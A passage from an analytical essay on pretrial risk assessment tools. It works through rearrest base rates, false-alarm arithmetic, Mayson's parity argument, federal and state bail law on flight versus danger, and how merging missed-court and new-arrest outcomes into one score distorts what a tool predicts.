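New Jersey's rates are higher, partly because its courts follow people for up to 22 months. Of the defendants released after an arrest in 2023, 17.6 percent faced a new charge for an indictable offence, roughly the equivalent of a felony, according to New Jersey Courts. Only 1 percent faced a charge in the most serious category, which covers the worst violent crimes and most gun crimes. Under a broader definition of violence, the overall rate was more than 7 percent. Among defendants whom the PSA did not flag for violence, 7.7 percent were charged with a new violent offence, compared with 20.3 percent of those it flagged.

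Longer cases also leave more time for a rearrest. New Jersey's rate for indictable offences was just under 14 percent from 2017 to 2019, rose above 20 percent during the pandemic, and then fell to 17.6 percent. Part of the rise reflects slower courts. More than three-quarters of cases from the first two years finished within the tracking period, but fewer than half of those from 2023 did. Suppose a defendant has a steady 1.3 percent chance of rearrest each month. Over a 12-month case, his chance of at least one rearrest is 1 − 0.987¹², or about 15 percent. Over 18 months it is 21 percent, although he is no more dangerous. If the builder of a risk assessment pools data from fast and slow courts without adjusting for case length, defendants in the slow courts will look more dangerous than they are.

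Expunging records can raise the measured rearrest rate. New Jersey expanded expungement, which removes a case from the court's data, and the people whose minor cases were removed were generally less likely to be rearrested. The defendants left in the data therefore have a higher rearrest rate than the full group the courts released.

The rarity of serious violence also makes prediction harder. Suppose a court releases 10,000 people and 2 percent of them, or 200, will be rearrested for violence. A tool flags 60 percent of those 200 and 15 percent of everyone else. That corresponds to an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.725, near the top of the range reviewers have found for real pretrial instruments.

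| | Will be rearrested for violence | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 1,470 | 1,590 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 8,330 | 8,410 |

Of the 1,590 people with a flag, 120 will be rearrested for violence, or 7.5 percent. More than nine flags in ten are false alarms. In general, if p is the base rate, s the share of future cases the tool flags and f the share of other people it flags, the proportion of flags that are correct is

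s × p / ( s × p + f × (1 − p) )

With the same s and f but a base rate of 30 percent, similar to the rate of missed court dates in Dane County, the proportion rises to 63 percent. The tool separates the two groups equally well in both cases, but when the outcome is rare, the people wrongly flagged outnumber those correctly flagged because they come from a much larger group.

Real results are similar. In Kentucky, 8.6 percent of the people the PSA flagged for violence were rearrested on a violent charge within six months. Some of the others may have been violent without being caught, so the true share of false alarms is probably lower than the recorded share. But suppose that police in the example catch only one violent offender in four, and that the tool flags uncaught offenders at the same rate as caught ones. The base rate is then 8 percent, and about three flags in four are still false.

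The flag can still be useful. Flagged defendants in the example are nearly four times as likely as the average defendant to be rearrested for violence, which could be a good reason to offer them help or ask more questions. Whether it is a good reason to jail them depends on how many people a court may detain to prevent one assault.

### Mayson's parity argument

Mayson asks whether the answer to that question differs for people who have not been accused of anything. She imagines a state that runs a risk tool at its Department of Motor Vehicles. The tool searches visitors' records to identify those with at least a 16 percent chance of arrest in the next six months, and the state jails them briefly. Most people would object. Yet a risk of about 16 percent was enough to put a defendant in the highest category of a Florida pretrial tool, and reformers were proposing to detain high-risk defendants.

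Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a given risk of future crime does not justify restraining a person who is not accused of a crime, then that risk is not a sufficient reason by itself.
2. The state may restrain an equally dangerous defendant only if something about being a defendant supplies the missing reason.
3. Constitutional law does not clearly supply one.
4. Morality does not clearly supply one either.
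5. Nor do the practical costs and benefits, which are about the same for both people.
6. So the state has no more authority to restrain the defendant than to restrain the other person.

She calls this conclusion the parity principle. It applies only to restraint for general danger, meaning future crime unrelated to the current case, and not to restraint for flight risk or threats to witnesses.

Mayson compares two people who are equally dangerous after all the evidence has been counted, including any criminal charge. She accepts that a charge can be evidence of danger, but it would be a mistake to count it again on the ground that defendants are more dangerous than other people on average. Baughman, by contrast, objects to judges weighing the evidence behind the charge at all before trial.

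Mayson notes that the Supreme Court requires probable cause for extended pretrial restraint but has never held that probable cause alone is enough. In *Salerno*, the 1987 decision that upheld pretrial detention based on dangerousness, the Court weighed public safety against individual liberty. The same weighing could apply to anyone, and the Court's examples included people who faced no criminal charge, such as enemy aliens in wartime.

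The moral replies start from the defendant's probable guilt or from the state's responsibility for releasing him. Albert Alschuler suggests that a person who has probably committed a serious crime has abused his freedom and can lose some of it. Mayson answers that this restrains people for unproven guilt, and that fewer than 70 percent of felony arrests lead to conviction. She admits that her answer is not decisive, because the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt comes from final judgments and might not extend to short restraints before trial. But anyone relying on probable guilt would have to say which offences count, how strong the evidence must be, and whether a probable murderer may be held longer than a more dangerous probable shoplifter.

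Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen argue instead that the state shares responsibility for what a defendant does after release because it already had him in custody. This assumes that the state was entitled to keep him. Suppose health officials quarantine a nurse who has treated Ebola patients and release her when the quarantine ends, and a week later she assaults her husband. Few people would blame the officials, who had no right to hold her any longer. Unlike a quarantine, an arrest gives the state some warning of future crime, but Mayson thinks a duty to prevent crime does not create a right to use any particular means.

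The warning may still matter in practice, since the state has already found and arrested the defendant. Mayson tests this with rough figures for ten people who each have a 10 percent chance of committing an aggravated assault. Detaining a felony defendant until the end of his case costs about $40,300 on average, so detaining ten costs $403,000. That prevents one assault, which she estimates would cost the victim and society $119,812. Arresting ten people who are not already defendants would add $9,000. Detention breaks even at a risk of 33.6 percent for the defendants and 34.4 percent for the others, a difference too small for any current tool to detect.

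This is the weakest step in the argument. The $9,000 covers arrests but not finding the ten people, which would mean analysing records on a large part of the population. Mayson expects that to become cheap as governments merge their databases, but the loss of privacy would be a harm in itself. Suppose the total came to $10,000 for each person detained, instead of her $900 for the arrest. The threshold for people who are not defendants would rise to about 42 percent, and parity would fail for people whose risk is between 34 and 42 percent. But the threshold for defendants would still be about four times the rate of violent rearrest among the people flagged in Kentucky, so a judge could not use this reply to defend detaining all of them. A graver expected harm, such as murder, would justify detention at a much lower risk, while counting more of the harm jail does to detainees would raise the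 threshold again.

Parity does not by itself forbid detention. Some scholars hold that the state may never lock up responsible adults merely to prevent future crimes, and on that view parity would also rule out pretrial detention for general danger. Mayson thinks a high enough risk can justify detention, and proposes a minimum of a substantial risk of serious violence within six months. She expects that in practice the people who meet it may all be defendants credibly charged with recent serious crimes. She calls it a real concern that a government could also achieve parity by restraining more people who have not been accused of anything.

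The argument does not apply to the goal of court appearance. A person with no pending case has no court date to miss, so there is no equally risky non-defendant. A court may restrain a defendant to secure his attendance because the case cannot proceed without him, and for the same reason it can sometimes hold a reluctant witness who is accused of nothing. Neither power implies that defendants have a weaker right to liberty in general. The power to monitor a defendant to bring him to trial therefore does not settle whether a court may monitor him to prevent a theft.

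### Measures against danger

A no-contact order forbids a defendant to approach or communicate with a particular person. It suits a man accused of threatening his former partner, because it restricts only his contact with the person he may endanger, and if he appears at her door the police can act before he does anything worse. New York judges can issue protective orders as conditions of release, although the state's bail law is often said to exclude danger as a consideration. Civil courts can also issue restraining orders against people who face no criminal charge, so this restraint for danger already largely passes Mayson's test. But the order depends on the defendant obeying it or someone reporting him when he does not.

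Supervision can involve regular meetings with an officer, drug tests or an electronic ankle bracelet. Judges assign it to people they already consider risky, so a high rearrest rate among those people doesn't show that supervision fails. In New York, Newsday found a rearrest rate of 35 percent in cases with supervised release, compared with 17 percent in all cases. Marie VanNostrand, an analyst quoted by Newsday, said that people on supervised release are more likely to have several serious cases in their history. The City (2022) reported, from a year and a half of court data, that 41 percent of people in the supervised release programme were rearrested, including 6.5 percent for violent felonies. In 2018 Mayson wrote that almost nothing was known about how far measures short of detention reduce serious violence before trial.

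Detention is the surest way to keep a defendant from harming the public, but only while it lasts. A detained defendant may lose his job or home and be more likely to offend after his release. A study that stops at the end of the case will miss these later offenses. Suppose a court detains 100 people until their cases end and releases 100 similar people. Over two years, 15 of the released group are rearrested before their cases end and another 15 afterwards. None of the detained group is rearrested during the case, but 30 are afterwards. A study of the pretrial period alone would show that detention prevented 15 rearrests, when over two years it prevented none. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Does New York's Bail Reform Law Impact Recidivism?* (2023) therefore follows people for at least two years, by which time most of those initially jailed have been released.

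Center for Effective Public Policy's *Pretrial Detention* (2024) cites no randomized trials of detention, because practical and ethical constraints often make them impossible. The available studies instead compare similar defendants whom courts happened to treat differently, and the quality of these comparisons varies.

An influential early report came from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which also developed the PSA. According to Mother Jones' *Study* (2013), the report found that low-risk defendants held for two or three days were nearly 40 percent more likely to commit new crimes before trial than those held for one day, and 17 percent more likely to do so within two years. These increases are relative, so if 10 in 100 of the people held for one day had offended before trial, about 14 in 100 of those held longer would have. The people held longer may also have differed in ways the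 records do not show, such as having nobody to collect them from jail, so the study probably cannot establish how much of the increase the extra days caused.

Later work gives some support to the concern. Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson found that detaining misdemeanor defendants in Harris County substantially increased their chance of a new charge within eighteen months. *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* (2022) cites a review of more than 100 studies which suggests that custody can worsen later outcomes, although those studies compare custodial with community sanctions in general, not only before trial.

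Dobbie, Goldin and Yang analysed 421,850 cases from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County and found that release had no detectable effect on new crime over the two years after the bail hearing, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Evidence that a single day in jail causes immediate and long-lasting harms*. That result would fit with jail preventing some offences during the case and causing about as many later. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers relied on the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges, so hidden differences between released and detained defendants are much less of a problem.

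However, that kind of comparison applies only to defendants on whom judges disagree. We can learn little from it about someone nearly every judge would detain, such as a man who has bought a gun and sent his former partner a photograph of it. Keeping him in jail for the next few weeks might save her life, even if jail makes him somewhat more likely to steal a car two years later. Detaining the shoplifter would prevent only a few thefts, so even a small increase in later offending could leave the public worse off.

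## Why the law asks separate questions about appearance and danger

Even when jailing a defendant would make the public safer, a judge may have no legal power to do it. American bail law often allows a measure for one purpose but not for the other. Gouldin argues from this that judges must assess flight and danger separately, and that any tool meant to help them should score the two separately as well. Her legal case rests on four premises:

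1. Whether bail is excessive depends on the purpose it serves.
2. Prosecutors need stronger evidence to detain someone for danger than for flight.
3. Danger can justify detention only for certain charges, while a serious risk of flight can justify it for any charge.
4. Money bail exists to bring defendants back to court.

A judge cannot apply these rules using a single figure for both risks. Some of the premises are weaker than others, however, and the fourth is partly wrong about federal law.

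### Excessive bail

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive bail but does not define it. In *U.S. v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the detention of Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro, whom a trial court had jailed as dangerous while they faced charges involving 35 acts of racketeering. An appeals court had ruled that detention on this ground, which the Bail Reform Act of 1984 allowed, was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court disagreed, with three justices dissenting. The majority regarded the detention as regulation rather than punishment because Congress was trying to prevent crimes by people on release and had limited detention to serious charges. The Act also gave defendants a prompt hearing, a lawyer, written reasons and a quick appeal.

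To decide whether bail is excessive, the majority compares the restriction with the interest the government wants to protect. If the government admits that its only interest is preventing flight, a court must set bail "at a sum designed to ensure that goal, and no more".

Suppose a $2,000 bond would bring a defendant back to court, but the judge sets $20,000 because she worries that he will commit a burglary. If preventing flight is the only interest the government has claimed, the other $18,000 is excessive. If the judge relied on a single score that combined the risks of flight and new crime, a court reviewing the bond would struggle to tell how much of it was meant to prevent flight.

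This premise supports a narrower conclusion than Gouldin draws from it. The Court was describing a case in which the government admits to only one interest. When prosecutors claim both interests, a court can compare the restriction with both, and the test does not require it to measure each one separately. Defendants have also gained little from the test in practice. Gouldin finds few successful excessive-bail claims since 1987, and courts have held that bail is not excessive merely because the defendant cannot afford it, as long as the risk of flight justifies the amount.

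### Two standards of proof

To detain a defendant as dangerous, a federal judge must find that no conditions of release would reasonably assure the safety of others. The Act, as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), requires "clear and convincing evidence" for that finding. It sets no standard for flight risk, and courts have settled on a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. *United States v. Schenberger*, a federal case from New Jersey, states both standards.

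These standards of proof set how sure the judge must be of a finding about what release conditions can achieve. They are not cut-offs for a risk score, such as 50 percent for flight and 75 percent for danger. A judge might be almost certain that a defendant has a 20 percent chance of a new arrest, and equally certain that a curfew would deal with that risk.

But the judge still has to know which finding she is making. Suppose she concludes from the evidence that, more likely than not, no release conditions would be enough, but she has real doubts. The prosecutors have met their burden if her concern is that the defendant will not appear, but not if it is that he will hurt someone. If she found only that he is "high risk," she would not know whether she could detain him. This is the firmest of the four premises because it comes from the Act's words and settled practice, and *Salerno* relied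 on the higher standard for danger when it upheld the Act.

### Charges for which danger counts

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *United States v. Himler* in 1986. Himler was charged with producing false identification documents. He had a larceny conviction and was on probation for possessing false identification. The trial judge reasoned that someone experienced in adopting false identities could disappear and was also a danger to the community, and detained Himler on both grounds.

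The Third Circuit held that danger could not support the order. A judge may detain someone only after a detention hearing, and the Act limits when a judge can hold one. Prosecutors can ask for a hearing if the charge is on a list that includes:

- violent crimes
- crimes punishable by death or life imprisonment
- drug crimes with a maximum sentence of ten years or more
- felonies that involve a child victim or a dangerous weapon
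- any felony, if the defendant has two or more earlier convictions for certain listed crimes.

For other charges, a judge can hold a detention hearing only if there is a serious risk that the defendant will flee, obstruct justice or threaten a witness or juror. Making false documents is one of these other charges, so Himler's supposed danger could affect his conditions of release but could not keep him in jail.

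Five other federal appeals courts have followed *Himler*, sometimes in uncomfortable cases. The First Circuit applied the rule to a man charged mainly with financial crimes, although prosecutors claimed he had plotted to kill his girlfriend's husband. The Fifth Circuit applied it to a doctor named Byrd, whom prosecutors called a danger to the community without offering evidence at his hearing. The judges in that case conceded that the limit "may be surprising". In 2006, Congress added felonies involving children or weapons to the list, and Gouldin notes that Byrd's charge, possession of child pornography, would now qualify.

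Judges disagree more about what happens once a hearing has begun. Suppose prosecutors obtain a hearing by showing a serious risk of flight, and the evidence then suggests that the defendant is dangerous but that release conditions could ensure he appears in court. *United States v. Gibson* (Kolar, 2019) describes two readings of the Act. Under the first, which it names after the case *Holmes*, the rules about hearings determine only whether one can be held, and the judge can then detain the defendant for either flight risk or danger. The Act's text gives this reading some support, since the provisions on hearings, detention and relevant factors all mention safety. Under the *Himler* reading, the judge can detain the defendant only for the reason that justified the hearing.

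Kolar, a federal magistrate judge in Indiana, chose the reading in *Himler*. Under the other reading, prosecutors could raise danger as an issue in an almost unlimited range of cases by first showing a risk of flight, and *Salerno* had upheld the Act partly because it covered so few cases. Most federal courts that have considered the question agree with Kolar, but some trial judges have rejected his view, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on it. The third premise is therefore only the majority view of the law.

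### A dangerous defendant who is unlikely to flee

Suppose federal prosecutors charge a bookkeeper with bank fraud. She has two earlier fraud convictions, and she committed one of those frauds while awaiting trial for the other. She has lived in the same house for twenty years, has no passport and has never missed a hearing. Say she has a 5 percent chance of missing a court date and a 40 percent chance of being arrested for fraud again.

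The defendant is dangerous in the Bail Reform Act's sense, even though nobody expects her to hurt anyone physically. In *United States v. P Delker*, the Third Circuit noted that Congress wanted courts to read danger more broadly than a risk of violence. But the Act's list of offences includes neither bank fraud nor her earlier crimes.

Suppose a woman has a 5 percent chance of missing court and a 40 percent chance of arrest. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one will happen is 1 − 0.95 × 0.60, or 43 percent. A man with a 40 percent chance of missing court and a 5 percent chance of arrest would receive the same combined score.

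| Decision | What the Act allows in her case | What a combined score of 43 percent invites |
|---|---|---|
| Detention hearing | None, as the charge is not listed and she is unlikely to flee | A hearing, if the judge takes the score as a sign of flight |
| Detention | None | Detention for flight, on the weaker standard of proof |
| Money bond | No more than her attendance requires, probably little or nothing | A large bond |
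| Other conditions | Limits aimed at fraud, such as a ban on handling clients' money | Travel limits and check-ins that do little to prevent fraud |

The judge must release her but can restrict what she does. If she defrauds someone else before trial, the victim may reasonably feel that the law should have let the judge jail her. Congress could allow that by adding fraud to the list. Until it does, a judge who detains her by treating her high score as evidence that she will flee is detaining her for a reason the Act excludes.

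Gibson's case was similar to this one, though he was much more likely to flee. He faced three counts of bank fraud, had no explanation for at least five missed court dates, and had reportedly fled from the police twice by car, once at up to 150 miles per hour. Kolar said that if he could have considered both danger and flight, the decision would have been "very easy" and Gibson would have gone to jail.

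Since Kolar could consider only flight, he had to ask whether any conditions would reasonably assure that Gibson came to court. He found a serious risk of flight, but the prosecutors had not shown that no conditions could manage it. He ordered home detention with location monitoring and made Gibson's mother responsible for supervising him. Mother and son stood to lose $20,000 if Gibson broke the terms. To make further fraud harder, Kolar allowed only one internet-connected device in the home, the mother's phone, which she had to keep with her.

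The ruling shows that the choice between one question and two can decide whether a person goes to jail. Kolar accepted that his reading could well put the community in more danger than the alternative, and said this might be bad public policy.

### What money bail is for

Gouldin's fourth premise starts from the federal Act's two provisions on money. One lets a judge require the defendant to pledge property, and the other a bail bond backed by a surety, someone who promises to pay if the defendant defaults. Both tie the amount to what is reasonably necessary to assure the defendant's appearance. A separate rule forbids any financial condition that results in the defendant's detention.

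She also argues from the rules on forfeiture, which determine when the court keeps the bail money. If a defendant loses his bail for missing court but not for committing a burglary, the bail gives him a reason to attend but no extra reason to obey the law. New York, Florida, Iowa, Massachusetts and Alaska tie forfeiture to nonappearance, and Arizona's courts read their statute similarly. In Maine, however, a defendant can also lose his bail by breaking other conditions of release.

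Gouldin reads federal law as following the same rule as New York, but federal appeals courts had already decided otherwise. *United States of America v. Vincent Gigante* (1996), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, concerned the alleged boss of the Genovese crime family. The trial judge had required a $1,000,000 bond, secured by the homes of the defendant's three children and their spouses, that would be forfeited if he committed any crime on release. The family argued that they could lose the homes only if he failed to appear. The appeals court disagreed, relying on a clause that lets judges impose any other condition needed for appearance and safety, and cited five other federal appeals courts that had reached the same view.

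The bail industry's complaints about such rulings reached Congress, where a House committee reported on a bill to allow forfeiture only when the defendant failed to appear, but Congress did not enact it. The fourth premise therefore describes many states better than it does the federal system, where courts can also order forfeiture of a bond as a penalty for new crimes.

Gouldin says there is no evidence that the threat of losing bail deters new crimes beyond the deterrent effect of the punishment for them. This seems right for an ordinary defendant with a few hundred dollars at stake. It is less obvious when the money belongs to relatives, who may have a strong reason to keep an eye on the defendant, as Gigante's children did.

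### Bail set high to keep people in jail

Supporters of the 1984 Act hoped it would stop judges from using flight risk as a pretext for jailing people they thought dangerous. In a statement apparently made before the Act, the Department of Justice described how a judge could "manufacture a reason, such as risk of flight".

The practice continued in some places. Gouldin quotes a Baltimore judge who set bail of $500,000 in 2015 for a teenager accused of throwing a traffic cone through a police car's windscreen during a protest. The judge said she could not guarantee public safety if he made bail. Another judge told the same newspaper that "the bail is really being set to keep the person in custody."

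These remarks show that the practice survives but not how common it is. Gouldin also cites figures showing that, among felony defendants who stayed in jail for their entire cases, only about one in ten had been denied bail. The rest could not pay the amount the judge had set. Some judges may have wanted these defendants to stay in jail. Others may have followed a schedule that sets bail by the charge, or never asked what the defendant could afford.

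A combined score makes the practice easier to hide. If a judge sets a $50,000 bond for the bookkeeper and her file contains a high combined score, the bond looks like a response to the evidence. If the file instead contains a very low score for missing court and a high score for new arrests, her lawyer can ask why someone so likely to attend needs such a large bond. The judge might still refuse to lower it, but would have to give a reason other than the risk of flight.

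### How four states divide the question

According to an R Street commentary, every state considers court appearance in setting bail, but some, including New York, do not consider public safety.

New York's statute has long directed judges to choose the control needed to secure the defendant's attendance. Gouldin reported in 2016 that judges there took danger into account anyway. In 2015, after a man on pretrial release killed a police officer, New York City's mayor, Bill de Blasio, supported a bill that would have let judges do so openly, but the legislature did not adopt it. Amendments in 2022 told judges to consider whether the alleged crime caused serious harm and whether the defendant had a history with guns. Both factors bear on danger, but the statute treats them as information relevant to his return to court. In 2026 Imai and colleagues still described New York as a state where judges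 are to consider only nonappearance, so the bookkeeper's 40 percent chance of arrest should not count against her there.

New Jersey law limits the purposes for which judges can use each pretrial measure. Voters amended the state constitution in 2014 so that a judge can deny release to secure appearance, protect others or prevent obstruction of the case. The accompanying statute lets judges impose money bail only to secure appearance, and expressly forbids imposing it for public safety or "for the purpose of preventing the release" of the defendant. A judge who thinks a defendant is too dangerous to release therefore has to say so and justify detention, and cannot instead set bail the defendant can't afford.

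Illinois went further in September 2023 and abolished money bail. Its earlier statute required judges to consider appearance and safety together when setting the amount. Under the new law, prosecutors who want a defendant jailed must ask for detention, either because he poses a real threat to others and faces one of the listed charges, or because he is likely to flee deliberately. The law calls this "willful flight" and states that isolated missed court dates are not by themselves evidence of it. This is close to Gouldin's distinction between flight and ordinary absence. Even a separate appearance score, if trained on all missed dates, would therefore not measure the risk of willful flight that an Illinois judge has to assess.

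The California statute Gouldin quotes requires judges setting bail to consider public safety, the seriousness of the charge, the defendant's record and the probability of appearance, and public safety "shall be the primary consideration". A California judge could therefore give the bookkeeper a larger bond because of her likely frauds, so Gouldin's fourth premise is wrong as a statement of California law. Gouldin also cites an article by Curtis Karnow, who argues that judges cannot do what the statute requires because the amount of bail is unrelated to whether a defendant is deterred from future crime. According to R Street, California courts cannot detain people solely because they are unable to pay, which limits judges' use of high bonds as a substitute for detention.

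The August 2025 executive order on cashless bail treats cash bail as protection against crime, an assumption closer to California's statute than to New Jersey's. The federal Act, by contrast, ties the amount of a bond to appearance. The order directs the Attorney General to list places that have largely ended cash bail for crimes that threaten public safety, so that agencies can consider withholding federal money. The order can pressure legislatures, but it does not amend any state's bail law.

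### Policy arguments and their evidence

Gouldin thinks that judges should separate the two risks even where no statute makes them.

One reason to ask separate questions is that merging the two risks may lead judges to overestimate both. In experiments by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, judges, like other people, trusted quick intuitions that were wrong. People also tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily recall an example, and judges can easily recall a released defendant who killed someone. Fear of such a case could make a forgetful defendant seem more likely to flee.

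The experiments are good evidence that judges make errors of this kind, but Gouldin cites none that compared judges who saw one score with judges who saw two. Showing two scores could also have the opposite effect. A judge who sees a moderate appearance score and a moderate arrest score may treat them as two reasons for alarm, even though a single moderate score would have seemed unremarkable.

Another argument for separate assessments is that they protect judges who release people. Judges admit that they have an incentive to detain. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a murder, her mistake may be front-page news, but nobody will know if she jails someone who would have done nothing wrong. Gouldin suggests that a score matching the legal rules would let a judge cite those rules when she releases someone. However, she could also cite a low combined score, and a separate high score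 for violence could make release harder to defend. Results from Utah are also discouraging, since judges there often required cash bail against the recommendation of the PSA, which reports separate scores.

Gouldin's argument about accountability is stronger, because part of it is a matter of logic. A court that records only "pretrial failure" cannot find out whether its judges are releasing too many people who abscond or too many who commit new crimes. Gouldin points out that the developers of the federal risk tool collected separate data on missed court dates and new crimes, then combined them in the score. Keeping the two apart would have taken little extra work. She also claims that the public would see a more open system as more legitimate, which is plausible but untested.

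She also argues that judges need to know which risk they face because different conditions suit different risks. Even a single condition can work differently for each. A GPS bracelet can help the police find a defendant who has fled, but it can only discourage him from committing a crime, since he can rob a shop while wearing it. This argument needs little statistical support, although how well most conditions work is still an open question. The federal Act lists fourteen kinds of condition but links only a few of them to a particular purpose, so it gives judges little help in matching conditions to risks.

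### The case for considering both together

The best legal reply to Gouldin is that legislatures have repeatedly put the two purposes in the same sentence. Under the federal Act, a judge must choose the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably assure the defendant's appearance "and the safety of any other person and the community". Florida's statute gives both as purposes of a bail determination. For serious drug charges, the federal Act presumes that no conditions can assure either appearance or safety, unless the defendant shows otherwise. A judge makes a single decision about each defendant, and it has to account for everything that might go wrong.

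Gouldin accepts part of this. In a footnote, she writes that a judge can consider the two risks together when both are present and the statute allows detention for either one. A man charged with armed robbery who has also bought a plane ticket would be such a case.

Combining the risks could even change whether he is jailed. Suppose that under the strictest available conditions he would still have a 12 percent chance of missing court and, independently, a 12 percent chance of committing a serious crime, and the judge would tolerate up to 15 percent for either risk alone. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.88², or about 23 percent. If the Act requires reasonable assurance of appearance and safety taken together, that total might be too high, although each risk is acceptable alone. Gouldin's footnote does not settle whether a judge can jail someone because two individually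 tolerable risks are too high when combined.

Even then, the judge would need clear and convincing evidence for the part of the decision that rests on danger, so she would still have to assess the risks of danger and nonappearance separately before adding them. A combined score would help only with the addition, which she could do herself from separate scores if she also knew how often the two outcomes occur together.

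A harder objection is that the rules in *Salerno*, *Himler* and the 1984 Act govern what a judge may find and order, not what a risk tool must predict. A judge with a combined score can still read the file, see that the bookkeeper has never missed a hearing, and conclude that she is not a flight risk. Federal judges already have some help with this. Gouldin notes that the reports they receive before bail hearings discuss the two risks separately, even though the federal tool merges them. Her conclusion about tools therefore depends on the claim that busy judges will rely on the combined score instead of assessing each risk themselves. That is easy to believe of a judge who has a few minutes for each case, but it cannot be proved from the statutes.

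## How a combined score changes what a tool learns

A combined score usually predicts "any pretrial failure". For each released person, the builder enters a 1 if the person missed court, had a new arrest, or both, and a 0 otherwise. Because the builder merges the two outcomes before fitting the formula, a judge cannot separate the two risks in the score, even after reading the whole file.

Let F stand for a missed court date and C for a new arrest. The model estimates the chance that at least one of them happens:

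P(F or C) = P(F) + P(C) − P(F and C)

Adding the first two terms double-counts people who do both, so the last term subtracts them once. If F and C are independent, P(F and C) is P(F) × P(C), and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − P(F)) × (1 − P(C)), the shortcut used to calculate the bookkeeper's 43 percent.

A 1 in the combined outcome column doesn't show what happened or how often. Suppose one person misses a scheduling hearing, another robs a bank, and a third misses five hearings and burgles three houses. Each is recorded as a single 1, and a wrong prediction about any of them counts equally when the tool's weights are fitted.

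### Equal scores and unequal harm

Suppose defendant A has a 30 percent chance of missing court and a 5 percent chance of a new arrest, and defendant B has the reverse. If the two events are independent, each defendant has a 33.5 percent chance of at least one of them (1 − 0.70 × 0.95). A perfectly accurate combined tool would give both defendants the same score.

If a new crime does ten times as much harm as a missed court date, and a missed date counts as 1 unit of harm, then A's expected harm is 0.30 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.80. B's is 0.05 × 1 + 0.30 × 10, or 3.05, nearly four times as much. The two would be equal only if a crime and a missed date did the same harm, which is roughly what anyone who ranks defendants by a combined score assumes.

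How much a new crime should count relative to a missed court date depends on the crime. Mayson's estimate for an aggravated assault, $119,812, is about 86 times the $1,400 that Dane County counts for a missed court date. A minor theft, such as shoplifting a sandwich, costs less than a missed court date.

Merging the outcomes also changes the typical positive case. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people, of whom 150 miss court and 100 are arrested again, including 40 who do both. The combined label is positive for 210 people (150 + 100 − 40). Of these, 110 only missed court, so more than half of the positive cases involve no arrest. If 10 of the new arrests are for violence, they make up less than 5 percent of the positive cases. A model could misclassify all 10 with hardly any effect on its measured accuracy.

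Real figures from Colorado look similar. Terranova and Ward (2020), in *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project*, followed 3,757 people released in seven counties. Of these, 851 missed court, 740 faced charges for a new offence, and 1,337 did at least one of the two. (One table prints 1,626 instead of 1,337, but that does not match the percentage beside it.) By subtraction, 254 people did both, and 597 only missed court, about 45 percent of the 1,337. Only 101 people faced a new charge for violence.

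The court also treated many of the absences as minor. Terranova and Ward sorted absences by the court's response and found that 642 people had missed at least one date without the court issuing a warrant or tightening the terms of release. The combined label gives such an absence the same weight as an assault.

### Features that cancel out

Developers choose and weight features by how much the target changes with them, so a feature that raises one outcome and lowers the other can look unimportant when the two are combined. Suppose defendants who look after small children miss court more often than others because babysitters cancel, but have fewer new arrests because they spend their evenings at home. The last column of the table below gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between these defendants and others at the usual 5 percent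 significance level.

| Outcome | Other defendants | Carers | Odds ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 15% | 20% | 1.42 | about 900 |
| New arrest | 10% | 5% | 0.47 | about 430 |
| Either (if independent) | 23.5% | 24% | 1.03 | about 114,000 |

A separate model for missed court dates would use being a carer to raise the score, and a separate model for arrests would use it to lower the score. In a combined model, the feature's odds ratio is so close to 1 that most developers would drop it. Carers would then get the same score as everyone else, although they are half as likely to be arrested.

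Complete cancellation is an extreme case of something more general. If the outcomes are independent for people with the same features, and a feature's effects are small, its weight in the combined model is approximately

w ≈ ( P(F) × f + P(C) × c ) / P(F or C)

where f is the weight it would have in a model of missed dates and c its weight in a model of new arrests. Each outcome influences the result in proportion to how often it happens, not how much harm it does. If 15 percent of people miss court and 1 percent are violent, a feature's link to missed dates counts fifteen times as much as its link to violence.

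The man arrested for stealing a bicycle, who had missed court before, and the woman with a pending charge changed places in the ranking when the target changed from missed dates to new arrests. Suppose that people with neither feature have a 15 percent chance of missing court and a 10 percent chance of a new arrest. With the odds ratios from that example, he has a 27 percent chance of missing court and a 12 percent chance of a new arrest, while her chances are 19 and 20 percent. Their chances of at least one of these outcomes are almost equal, at 36 and 35 percent. Both features have odds ratios for the combined outcome that round to 2, so a combined tool would give each person 2 points. The judge could not tell from the scores that her chance of a new arrest is about two-thirds higher than his.

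### Four combined tools

Some of the best-known risk tools still merge outcomes in their targets.

| Tool | Items | Outcomes merged in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) | 8 | Missed court, new arrest, technical violation |
| Ohio Risk Assessment System, Pretrial Assessment Tool (ORAS-PAT) | 7 | Missed court, new arrest |
| Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA) | 11 | Missed court, new arrest, revocation of release |
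| Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT) | 12 | Missed court, new arrest |

A technical violation is a breach of release conditions that is not itself a crime, such as skipping a meeting with a supervising officer. In a revocation, the court ends a person's release because of a new arrest or a technical violation.

Virginia introduced its tool in 2003. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) cites an estimate that about 34 million people live in the places that use it, which are all of Virginia and 59 counties elsewhere. The *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) Instruction Manual* (Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, 2021) lists the tool's factors as current supervision, current and pending charges, criminal history, missed court dates, violent convictions, employment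 and drug abuse.

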